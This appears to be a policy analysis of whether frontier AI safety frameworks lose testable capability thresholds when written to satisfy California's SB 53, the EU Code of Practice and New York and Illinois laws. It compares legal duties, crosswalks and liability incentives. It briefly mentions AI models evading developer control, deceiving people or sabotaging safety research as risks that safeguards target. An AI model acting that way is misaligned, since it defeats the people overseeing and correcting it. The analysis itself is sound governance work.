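# Do AI Safety Policies Lose Their Risk Thresholds When They Are Written to Satisfy Several Laws?

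## What risk thresholds and compliance crosswalks are

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer tests its most capable models for catastrophic risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what the developer will do if a test finds a dangerous ability. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stated actions, such as stronger security or a delayed release.

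The policies began as voluntary promises, and some now have legal force. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) take on a similar duty, and laws in New York and Illinois will apply from 2027.

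A single AI safety policy may now have to give engineers and executives a rule specific enough to stop a release, and give lawyers a filing that no regulator can easily show the company has broken. The same words can do both, but vaguer words serve the lawyers better. The question is whether thresholds lose their content when companies write them to satisfy several laws at once.

Either answer is plausible. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, argued in a blog post that under the law a company's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). But a company that can be fined for missing a published number has a good reason to stop publishing it.

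### How the policies spread

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

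A policy does not have to contain a threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting a model's development in eight. The thresholds that do exist are often loose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds.

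Those scores describe policies from before SB 53 took effect, so the law cannot have caused all of the policies' vagueness. Some companies may already have been drafting with the new rules in mind, though. A company whose threshold never had much content is also a poor test case, because the threshold had little detail to lose.

### The four parts of a threshold

A complete threshold describes a dangerous capability, names a test that shows whether a model has reached it, attaches a consequence, and fixes how much discretion the company keeps. Suppose a company publishes this invented rule:

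> We will not release a model that enables people with an undergraduate biology degree to produce a listed pathogen. We will treat a model as having this ability if 20 such people using it complete twice as many steps of our laboratory exercise as 20 people who have only a search engine. We will then hold the model back until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to get this help from it and failed. No executive can waive this rule.

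Each part can lose its content separately:

| Part | Original wording | Weakened wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Biology graduates can produce a listed pathogen | The model offers meaningful uplift in scenarios of severe biological harm |
| Test | Twice as many steps as the search-engine group | A holistic assessment of the evidence |
| Consequence | No release until outside testers have failed for 200 hours | Safeguards appropriate to the risk |
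| Discretion | No executive can waive the rule | Leadership may consider the state of the industry |

The entries in the right-hand column can be combined into one sentence: "Where a holistic assessment indicates that a model offers meaningful uplift in scenarios of severe biological harm, we will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk, and leadership may consider the wider state of the industry." It is hard to think of a test result that would prove the company had broken this commitment, though many readers would find it more mature than the original.

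Real policies contain wording of both kinds. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, which METR quotes, covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This wording specifies who gets the help, what they can do with it and the baseline, but it doesn't quantify "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues criticise the bare phrase "meaningful uplift" for this reason. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it loosens whenever a competitor releases something similar.

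The case for leaving the test partly open is stronger than the invented example suggests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the decision that a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Evaluations of dangerous abilities are imprecise, and a developer that relied on a single score would sometimes miss a danger. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Judgment can therefore err towards caution, but an outsider cannot tell in advance whether it will.

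The consequences a policy sets for crossing a threshold tend to be weakened by vague adjectives. Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, which is a firm commitment to apply safeguards, but almost any safeguard could count as "appropriate". Companies more often keep discretion through weak verbs. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) ranks wording by how strongly it binds, with "must", "will" and plain statements of present practice at the top, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations. Discretion also depends on who decides. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's rule that its leadership makes all final decisions, including the decision to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

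The parts also depend on one another. A strict consequence has no effect if the company can always find that the test was inconclusive, and an executive who can waive the result can make even a precise test irrelevant. A company could also set a measurable threshold that would never trigger, such as requiring biology graduates to complete fifty times as many steps. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scoring cannot detect when a company has set a threshold too high.

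### What a compliance crosswalk is

A compliance crosswalk is a document, or a way of drafting one, that matches each legal requirement to a company practice, often for several laws at once. The simplest form is a table. The three rows below use real legal duties, shortened, and an invented company.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Define measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Three risk tiers for biology |
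| Theft of the model | Describe cybersecurity practices | Set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers other than states | Encryption and access logs |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Response team and reporting calendar |

A lawyer who checks this table looks for empty cells. In the top row, the strict biology rule and its weakened version both fill the SB 53 cell, because the California provision covers how a company approaches thresholds but lets the company set their level. The word "measurable" in the EU Code should exclude some of the weaker wordings, if someone enforces it. A consequence stricter than any law requires has no row, so someone drafting from the table would have no reason either to delete it or to carry it over.

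Crosswalks are routine in information security and privacy, where one company may have to meet a dozen overlapping standards. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a concept crosswalk as a mapping that records that two items are related but not how. Its example links one standard's control on identity governance to a NIST control on account management. A reader cannot tell from the link whether the two controls are equivalent, whether they only overlap, or whether one is a precondition for the other.

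Scarfone and colleagues recommend crosswalks for pointing readers to further information, or for when few resources are available for the work. For closer comparison, they describe more demanding methods, including one in which the person making the map must mark each item as equal to, a subset of, a superset of, overlapping with or unrelated to its counterpart. Using that method to compare two versions of a safety policy would reveal a threshold that now covers less than it used to, while a crosswalk would still show the old and new thresholds as linked.

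NIST's *Crosswalks* (2020), a collection for its Privacy Framework, includes maps to European, Californian, Brazilian and Indian privacy law. It warns organisations not to assume that carrying out a mapped activity means they have complied with the corresponding law.

Crosswalks in AI safety take several forms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is an outsider's comparison of individual companies' policies with the EU Code's measure on thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the EU Code, with SB 53 as a secondary source. METR said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of various laws, so one document serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary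 of its framework under the EU Code.

A crosswalk is not harmful in itself, because a company could copy its strictest threshold into the right-hand column word for word without losing any of its content.

### Hollowing and its lookalikes

Hollowing is the loss of a threshold's content, in any of its four parts, while the document around it remains or grows. One way to check for it is to apply the old and new versions to the same test results. The threshold has lost content if the old version would have required the company to hold the model back and the new one would let it proceed. It has also lost content if outsiders could tell from the old version whether the company must hold the model back but cannot tell from the new one.

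Zhu uses a broader category, the material change, which is any revision that alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or the consequences. Most of these relate to the four parts. But Zhu applies them to every commitment in a policy, including those on governance and security, so counting material changes does not show how many thresholds have been hollowed.

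The length of a safety policy is a poor guide to whether it has kept its risk thresholds. Laws require passages on subjects such as incident reporting and internal responsibilities, and a company can add these while leaving its rule on biological risk unchanged. The extra pages are not evidence that the policy has lost its thresholds, and they do not make up for a missing threshold test.

Corrections are harder to recognise. Suppose the laboratory exercise in the invented rule is so easy that people double their score with almost any chatbot, including ones that no expert considers dangerous. The company then has good reason to set a harder exercise. Fewer models will trigger the rule, which looks like weakening, but the rule still has all four parts. In a genuine correction, the company replaces what it removed with something equally definite and gives a reason that others can examine. Stelling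 and colleagues point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. But a reason alone does not make a change a correction, because a company can also explain why it removed a commitment, as Anthropic did at length when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

A company may also move a commitment to another document. Zhu codes this separately from removal, after checking companion documents for the missing text. It then matters whether the commitment keeps its wording and force. The fine under SB 53 applies to the framework that a company publishes to satisfy the law, so a threshold that moves from that framework to a voluntary policy probably loses legal backing even if its wording stays the same. The reverse move would strengthen it.

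All of this concerns published texts. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. When a threshold is hollowed out, the public loses its means of checking the company, but this does not prove that the company has become less careful.

### What would count as evidence

The hypothesis is that thresholds have lost content and that drafting for several laws caused the loss. Comparing policy versions part by part can show whether content was lost. Establishing the cause is much harder, because the laws arrived in the same years as intense competition and rapid changes in the models.

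The strongest evidence would be a company replacing its own number or definition with a statute's wording. A gap between two documents that one company maintains at the same time, one for legal purposes and one voluntary, would be nearly as strong. If the legal document is looser about the same risk, competition is an unlikely explanation, because it would affect both documents. The hypothesis would also gain support if companies kept the parts of a threshold that some law covers and dropped the parts that no law covers. Timing is weaker evidence, because a loss that follows a law may be unrelated to it, and a loss shortly before a law may reflect lawyers preparing for it.

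Several findings would count against the hypothesis. Companies might keep their thresholds intact in the legal documents, or make them more measurable because the EU Code requires it. Thresholds might have weakened just as fast before any of the laws were expected, or at developers the laws do not cover. The new wording might also suggest another cause. For example, if a clause lets a company relax its safeguards once a rival releases a comparable model without them, competition would explain the clause without a crosswalk. And if some companies tightened their thresholds while others under the same laws loosened them, legal drafting could not be a sufficient cause of hollowing, and the explanation would have to include whatever differed between the companies.

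## What the laws require and how a policy is mapped to them

As of December 2026, a leading AI developer's safety policy has to satisfy SB 53 and, if the developer offers its models in Europe, the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have chosen to meet the AI Act by signing the EU Code, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law that adds a yearly audit. The table is based on METR's comparison of these four sets of requirements, updated in July 2026.

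| | SB 53 | EU Code | RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and audit |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | European AI Office, from 2 August 2026 | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
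| Annual revenue | More than $500 million for most duties | No minimum | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |

The European rules cover more models than the state laws do. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used a tenth of the computing power set as the threshold in the state laws, although the AI Office can exempt a model above the European threshold or include one below it. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years.

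The three state laws are nearly identical. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original article with wording taken largely from SB 53. It also adopted California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The clause on thresholds is the same, word for word, in all three laws. A company that maps its thresholds to four regimes is therefore mostly reconciling two texts, one Californian and one European.

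A company that does not sign the EU Code, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. In guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission suggests that such a company carry out "a gap analysis" comparing its own measures with those in the Code. This analysis is very similar to a crosswalk.

Federal law could displace the state laws. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's and California's as possible targets. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would adopt the content of the California, New York and Illinois acts and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).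 If Congress copied the threshold clause unchanged, companies would answer to one American regulator but would have no new duty to make their thresholds measurable.

### Which harms count

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

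- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, which excludes more than a reader might expect from the numbers. A model that committed a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses, but no single incident would reach the minimum. A criminal gang that used a model to help plan a devastating cyberattack would probably fall outside the definition too, because people would be directing the model. The definition also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

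The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks much easier for malicious people, so it covers the gang. Harmful manipulation, which no state law lists, means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, for example through personalised deception. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and the concentration of power.

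SB 53's figures measure harm rather than ability, and a developer cannot test an unreleased model for 50 deaths. The developer can test whether the model helps biology graduates complete more steps of a laboratory exercise, and then argue about whether that ability could lead to 50 deaths. A policy that only copied the statutory figures would look precise but would no longer contain a threshold the developer could test.

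### Describing a threshold and justifying one

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects. One of them is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Because the law asks the company to describe its own approach, the company decides how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold, which test shows this, and whether there are several tiers or one.

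The company also chooses what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Separate items on the list require it to describe how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. No provision forbids releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, but if the company writes such a ban into its framework, the ban is binding because the company must comply with the framework.

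Suppose a company published this sentence: "Our experts review test results for each model and decide whether its capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, in which case we strengthen our safeguards." It would probably satisfy SB 53's items on thresholds and safeguards, even though it contains nothing an outsider could check.

An earlier draft of the bill would have been harder to satisfy with a sentence like that. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments requiring developers to state capability thresholds in their transparency reports as well as in their safety protocols, and to disclose when a model exceeded them. The final act instead requires the report accompanying a new model to summarise the company's risk assessments and their results. That summary might reveal that a model had crossed a threshold, but the act does not separately require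 developers to disclose it.

New York's wording is slightly stronger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects. The invented sentence looks weak by that standard because it gives no detail about how the experts decide. The act still doesn't set a threshold level or require a measurable threshold. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to implement it and contains a section on rulemaking, so the state may later be able to specify how much detail is enough.

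Under the EU Code, by contrast, a signatory must define risk tiers for each of the four listed risks in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable. It may use another kind of criterion only for a risk outside those four, and only if tiers do not suit that risk.

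Under the Code, signatories will also "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. The decision must include a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements in the model. If a company's tier began at a 50% success rate on a set of tasks and its model scored 45%, the company might have to treat the tier as reached because of the margin.

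These duties also let the company choose the tier, the margin and the level of risk it finds acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set their own risk tolerance, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. That holds as long as the framework stays the same, but a company can revise its framework between models if it explains the change.

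The Code's glossary does not define "measurable", so it does not make clear whether a panel of experts can measure a tier by discussing it. A tier that only the company's own panel could apply would fit badly with the Code's requirement that other researchers be able to reproduce the results of model evaluations. The Code does let companies express their estimates of risk in qualitative terms, such as "moderate" or "critical", but that permission covers estimates of the probability and severity of harm, and the tiers have to be defined by capabilities.

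The stricter reading is therefore the better one, but it will constrain companies only if the AI Office adopts it. The Office's tools include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Publication, outside review and updates

California requires companies to publish the whole framework, apart from redactions that protect matters such as trade secrets and public safety. The EU Code requires them to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, but to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Of the two, only the Code requires a measurable threshold, and it does not guarantee that the public will see it. A company could therefore remove a number from its public policy, keep it in the AI Office's copy, and perhaps comply with both.

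SB 53 makes this less certain because the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it has "used". If a company uses measurable tiers to satisfy the EU Code, a Californian document that mentions only expert judgement might be incomplete, or even misleading, which SB 53 also prohibits. But a general account of the company's approach might be enough. New York's law requires detail, so the argument for disclosing the tiers is stronger there.

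The security rules also differ in whether a company must describe its measures or meet a standard. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models, which are the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy. The EU Code requires signatories, at a minimum, to defend against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

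SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties for outside review, and a developer that used none could arguably comply by saying so. Signatories of the EU Code must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or they search early and find no suitable evaluator. In their report to the AI Office, signatories must explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

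Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the state's act in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework requirements, explain any material deviations and examine internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

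METR describes this as a procedural audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could compare test records with a threshold of 50% on a named set of tasks, but would have much less to compare if the framework promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The audit therefore makes a definite threshold more useful to the public, but doesn't require the company to have one.

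None of the laws prevents a company from weakening a threshold. The state laws require a yearly review of the framework. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so as written, the laws could let it apply a looser threshold for several weeks before the public learned of it. Under the EU Code, signatories must record every update in a changelog, with reasons, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of its approval. They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate.

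The EU Code does include a general safeguard against decline. It requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. But the glossary defines best practice by what AI providers accept as best. If all the leading companies dropped their numerical thresholds, best practice would no longer include them, and a regulator would have to rely on outside research to show that such thresholds were still feasible.

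### From a legal clause to a finished threshold

The November 2025 version of METR's template policy has a key that marks each passage by its origin, using four categories. The first is for text derived from the EU Code's specific list of framework contents or from the AI Act. The second is for text derived from the Code's broader requirement for a "high-level description" of how a company assesses and reduces risk. The third is for text derived from SB 53. The fourth is for passages that do not come directly from any of these, including example methods and best practices.

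The marking would make it easy for a company to delete everything in the last category, but METR says that best practices no clause mentions individually may still be necessary because the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework. In other passages, a law requires reasoning that a template cannot supply. For example, the template schedules lighter tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles, then leaves a bracketed instruction to add the justification that the Code requires.

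The EU Code describes the risk of cyber offence, and the August 2025 version of METR's template repeats that description almost word for word. The Code also requires a measurable tier for the risk but does not define one, so METR wrote its own. A model reaches METR's tier if it could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself for no more than it would cost to hire human experts.

To make this capability testable, METR adds that a model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Testers must first use techniques that bring out the model's full ability. A company whose model had already passed this test would need to write a higher tier, because the Code requires one that the model has not reached.

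Before a company develops a model that reaches the tier, the template requires security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing the model, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and make its "best effort" to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter its output.

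Almost everything that makes this clause specific comes from METR, not from the law. According to the template, its tier definitions and safeguards are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice", and developers may adopt alternatives. A company could replace eight hours with forty and still have a measurable tier, but it would have to justify the change to the AI Office.

The template also shows how a carefully drafted threshold can miss part of the risk it is meant to cover:

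- The cyber tier concerns attacks that a model carries out by itself. The EU Code also covers help for human attackers, and METR suggests that companies consult other work to write tiers for that.
- The tier for chemical and biological weapons refers to more than 100 deaths, while SB 53's definition starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries. METR published this version six weeks before California's governor signed the act.
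- The same tier leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which both laws list. METR's reasons are that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that nuclear material is extremely hard to obtain.
- For harmful manipulation there is no tier at all, only a note that the company should define a measurable one.

METR offered the template as an example and warned that it might not fully comply with the Code, so these are not failures on its part. But a crosswalk that recorded only whether the policy had a passage on each risk would mark the cyber and weapons rows complete.

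### Two ways of combining the laws

A drafter who must satisfy several laws can take the strictest rule on each point or write down only what all the laws have in common. The table applies both methods to SB 53 and the EU Code, using METR's cyber tier as the company's starting point. The sentences in quotation marks are invented.

| Point | Strictest rule | Shared minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | Attacks by the model alone and attacks by people it helps | Attacks by the model alone |
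| Threshold | 50% success on eight-hour challenges, and a higher tier not yet reached | "We define and assess thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities" |
| Decision to release | Only if the risk is acceptable after a safety margin | "We review test results and safeguards before release" |
| Harmful manipulation | A measurable tier | No tier |
| Changes to the policy | Reasons for every update | Reasons for material changes |

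The shared minimum removes the threshold's test and replaces its consequence with a review. It also satisfies only the more lenient law. Each regime's duties apply in full, so a company that has signed the EU Code must include measurable tiers even though California does not require them. A single document that complies with every law has to meet the strictest rule on every point.

This limits how a crosswalk could weaken a threshold. A signatory could still publish the shared minimum in California and keep a fuller framework for the AI Office. It could also write one document that relies on a lenient reading of "measurable", or fail to comply and expect no enforcement. A company that has not signed the Code has more freedom, because it can argue that some other method satisfies the AI Act.

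The strictest-rule method can be hard to apply because California's law is stricter about publication, while Europe's is stricter about content. Combining the strictest parts of each would produce a public document with measurable tiers and a justified rule for accepting risk, which neither law requires by itself. Such a document would clearly improve on an earlier policy that had no tier for manipulation, or no thresholds at all.

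It can still weaken a policy that was stricter than the law, because a crosswalk has rows only for what some law requires. In the invented biology rule, the EU Code would preserve a measurable tier, outside evaluation and a ban on proceeding while the risk was unacceptable, but not the 200 hours of outside testing or the ban on waivers.

The company can fix this by adding a column for its previous policy next to the laws and applying the strictest-rule method across all of them. The 200 hours and the ban on waivers would then appear as requirements the new draft fails to meet, and someone would have to decide openly whether to drop them.

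## How legal liability changes what a company is willing to write

Before a company publishes a safety policy, its lawyers look for sentences that a regulator could later use against it. The argument that this weakens thresholds has four premises:

1. The law makes the company answerable for following its own policy.
2. A regulator can prove a breach of a precise promise more easily than a breach of a vague one.
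3. The company chooses the wording.
4. Precise wording brings the company no benefit large enough to outweigh the added legal risk.

If all four are true, a company will write vaguer thresholds once they are legally binding, even if everyone acts in good faith. A lawyer may replace "200 hours of testing" with "appropriate testing" so that the company doesn't risk a lawsuit if the testers stop at 190 hours, while fully expecting it to do all 200.

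### What SB 53 makes a company answerable for

SB 53 requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework, and the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty if it does not (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. This rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. Suppose a company honestly misreads its framework, skips a required test, and announces that it complied. The exemption may cover the announcement, but the company has still broken its framework.

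Vague wording therefore makes a breach harder to prove, and it makes the company's own reading of the policy look more reasonable if someone calls a statement misleading. The act slightly reduces the risk of precise wording, because the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. A company that stopped testing at 190 hours would probably not pay much.

The company isn't entirely free to choose its wording. The act's opening findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", and a later clause requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The Attorney General could argue that a threshold based entirely on the company's opinion is not objective. But the company would probably have the better case, because the clause on thresholds only requires it to describe its approach.

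The company can also change its wording later, which weakens the argument. A company that has promised 200 hours and wants to stop at 60 can amend its framework the day before the release and publish its justification later. If a company can get out of a precise promise this easily, it has less need to write a vague one. But amending the framework only helps with a breach the company sees coming, so it doesn't help if a team forgets a test.

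### Two drafts of one threshold

Suppose a company is choosing between two invented versions of a threshold for cyberattacks. The first is numerical:

> A model is high-risk if it solves at least 20 of the 40 hacking challenges in our expert set. We will not release a high-risk model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards.

The other relies on judgment:

> A model is high-risk if, in our holistic judgment of all the available evidence, it could contribute to severe harm. We will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a high-risk model.

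The company's next model solves 23 challenges. Outside testers spend 60 hours on it, and the company releases it. To show that the company broke its framework, California would need different evidence under each draft:

| | Numerical draft | Judgment draft |
|---|---|---|
| The model was high-risk | A score sheet showing 23 out of 40 | Records showing that the company itself judged the model high-risk |
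| The company broke its promise | Testers' logs showing 60 hours, and the release date | Expert evidence that the safeguards were not "appropriate" |
| Likely defence | Someone ran the test incorrectly | The company weighed the evidence and reached a different view |

The state could build its case on three documents under the numerical draft, but under the judgment draft the case would become a dispute between expert witnesses, in a field where experts often disagree about what a test shows.

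The state could still prove some violations of the judgment draft. For example, minutes might show that the safety team judged the model high-risk and that an executive released it with no safeguards. If employees who assess these risks report such a violation to the Attorney General, SB 53 protects them from retaliation. But the proof now depends on internal records of what people thought, and a company that expects litigation may write fewer of them.

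The numerical draft also has a legal advantage. Suppose the model had solved only 17 challenges, and criminals later used it in a serious attack. The company could show that the model was below the published threshold and that the framework required nothing more. Under the judgment draft, the state could argue in hindsight that the evidence had pointed to a high risk. A company that worries more about blame after a disaster than about missing its own targets might therefore prefer the numerical draft. Its protection is incomplete, because a court applying another law would not have to accept the company's threshold as the right standard.

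### Fines and revenue

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, though lawmakers had earlier considered $10 million. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. In the example, the state might count both the release and a statement in the model's transparency report that the company had followed its framework. A fine of $2 million would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at the act's $500 million minimum, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

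New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and to ask a court to order a company to change its conduct, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. European fines can be far larger, up to 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

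California's fines alone would hardly justify redrafting a policy, and they would do little to enforce a precise promise. If doing the missing 140 hours of testing delayed the model by a week, and the model earned $10 million a week, the company would save money by breaking its promise and paying the fine. I expect lawyers to worry more about the investigation, the internal documents that come out in a lawsuit, and a court's finding that the company broke its own safety rules.

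The European fine is large enough by itself to affect how a company drafts its policy, but the EU Code leaves less room for a draft that relies on the company's judgment instead of measurable risk tiers. The Code requires those tiers, so the AI Office could object to the draft without showing that the company had misjudged any model. Because the Code is voluntary, the Office would have to base a fine on a breach of the AI Act itself, but it could use the missing tier as evidence.

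### The case for a modest promise that binds

Making a commitment legally binding can also strengthen it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it believes frontier developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It argued that the law makes existing transparency practices mandatory, so developers cannot quietly abandon them "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". Companies are most tempted to drop voluntary safety commitments at those times, because the commitments become harder to keep.

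A weaker promise can do more for safety if the company always keeps it. Suppose one company voluntarily promises 200 hours of outside testing for each high-risk model. It does the testing for three models out of ten but skips it for the other seven because rivals are about to release theirs. A second company is legally required to do 80 hours and does them for all ten. The first company averages 60 hours per model and the second averages 80. The first company's seven models with no outside testing matter more than the difference in averages, because a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe.

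A binding promise is also easier for other people to check. Employees who report a breach have some protection, and a large developer must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. A company also has less reason to fear that rivals will undercut it by skipping tests if it knows they must follow their own policies.

Liability may even make a policy more honest. Suppose a company promises 200 hours of testing that it never expected to do. The promise misleads the public, and legislators who believe it may decide they don't need to act. A lawyer who insists on changing 200 to 80 would then improve the policy.

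I find this convincing for modest promises but not for vague ones. If the second company did only 50 of the 80 hours of testing it promised, the state could prove it. A company that promised "appropriate testing" could test none of seven models and claim that no testing was appropriate. Fear of liability could lead a company to lower its number or to remove it. Either change gives up some testing, but removing the number also gives up the means of checking whether the company kept its promise.

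Anthropic's claim is also fairly narrow, because it concerns transparency practices. SB 53 still lets a company drop any particular threshold as long as it publishes a justification.

### Complaints and enforcement so far

The clearest public dispute over whether a company had followed its own framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework calls for special safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model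 without them.

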